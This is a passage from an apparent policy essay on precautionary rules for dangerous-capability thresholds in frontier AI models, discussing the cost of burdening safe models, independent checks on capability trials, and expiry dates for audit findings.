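The rule catches every dangerous model in the group but burdens all the safe ones. This may be acceptable for known chemical and biological weapons, where OpenAI and Anthropic already follow much the same rule and the classifiers are cheap to run. But for a threshold that calls for a long pause or protection against state-backed theft, imposing those measures on 70 safe models would be extremely expensive, and the pressure Karnofsky described would return.

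A developer could respond to that pressure by arguing that a model was not in doubt, and Anthropic's old policy also left room for this argument. A rule prevents it only if it names the test and the result that counts. Someone independent should then check that the participants had the strongest version of the model, with its filters off, and that the researchers reported every result. An outsider can check these things much more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous. A fixed rule would therefore help more when the evidence is ambiguous, and changing the assessor would help more when the evidence is clear but the developer might misreport it.

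The rule would also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. By then the developers had released newer models, so any clearance based on the trial would have covered only the old ones.
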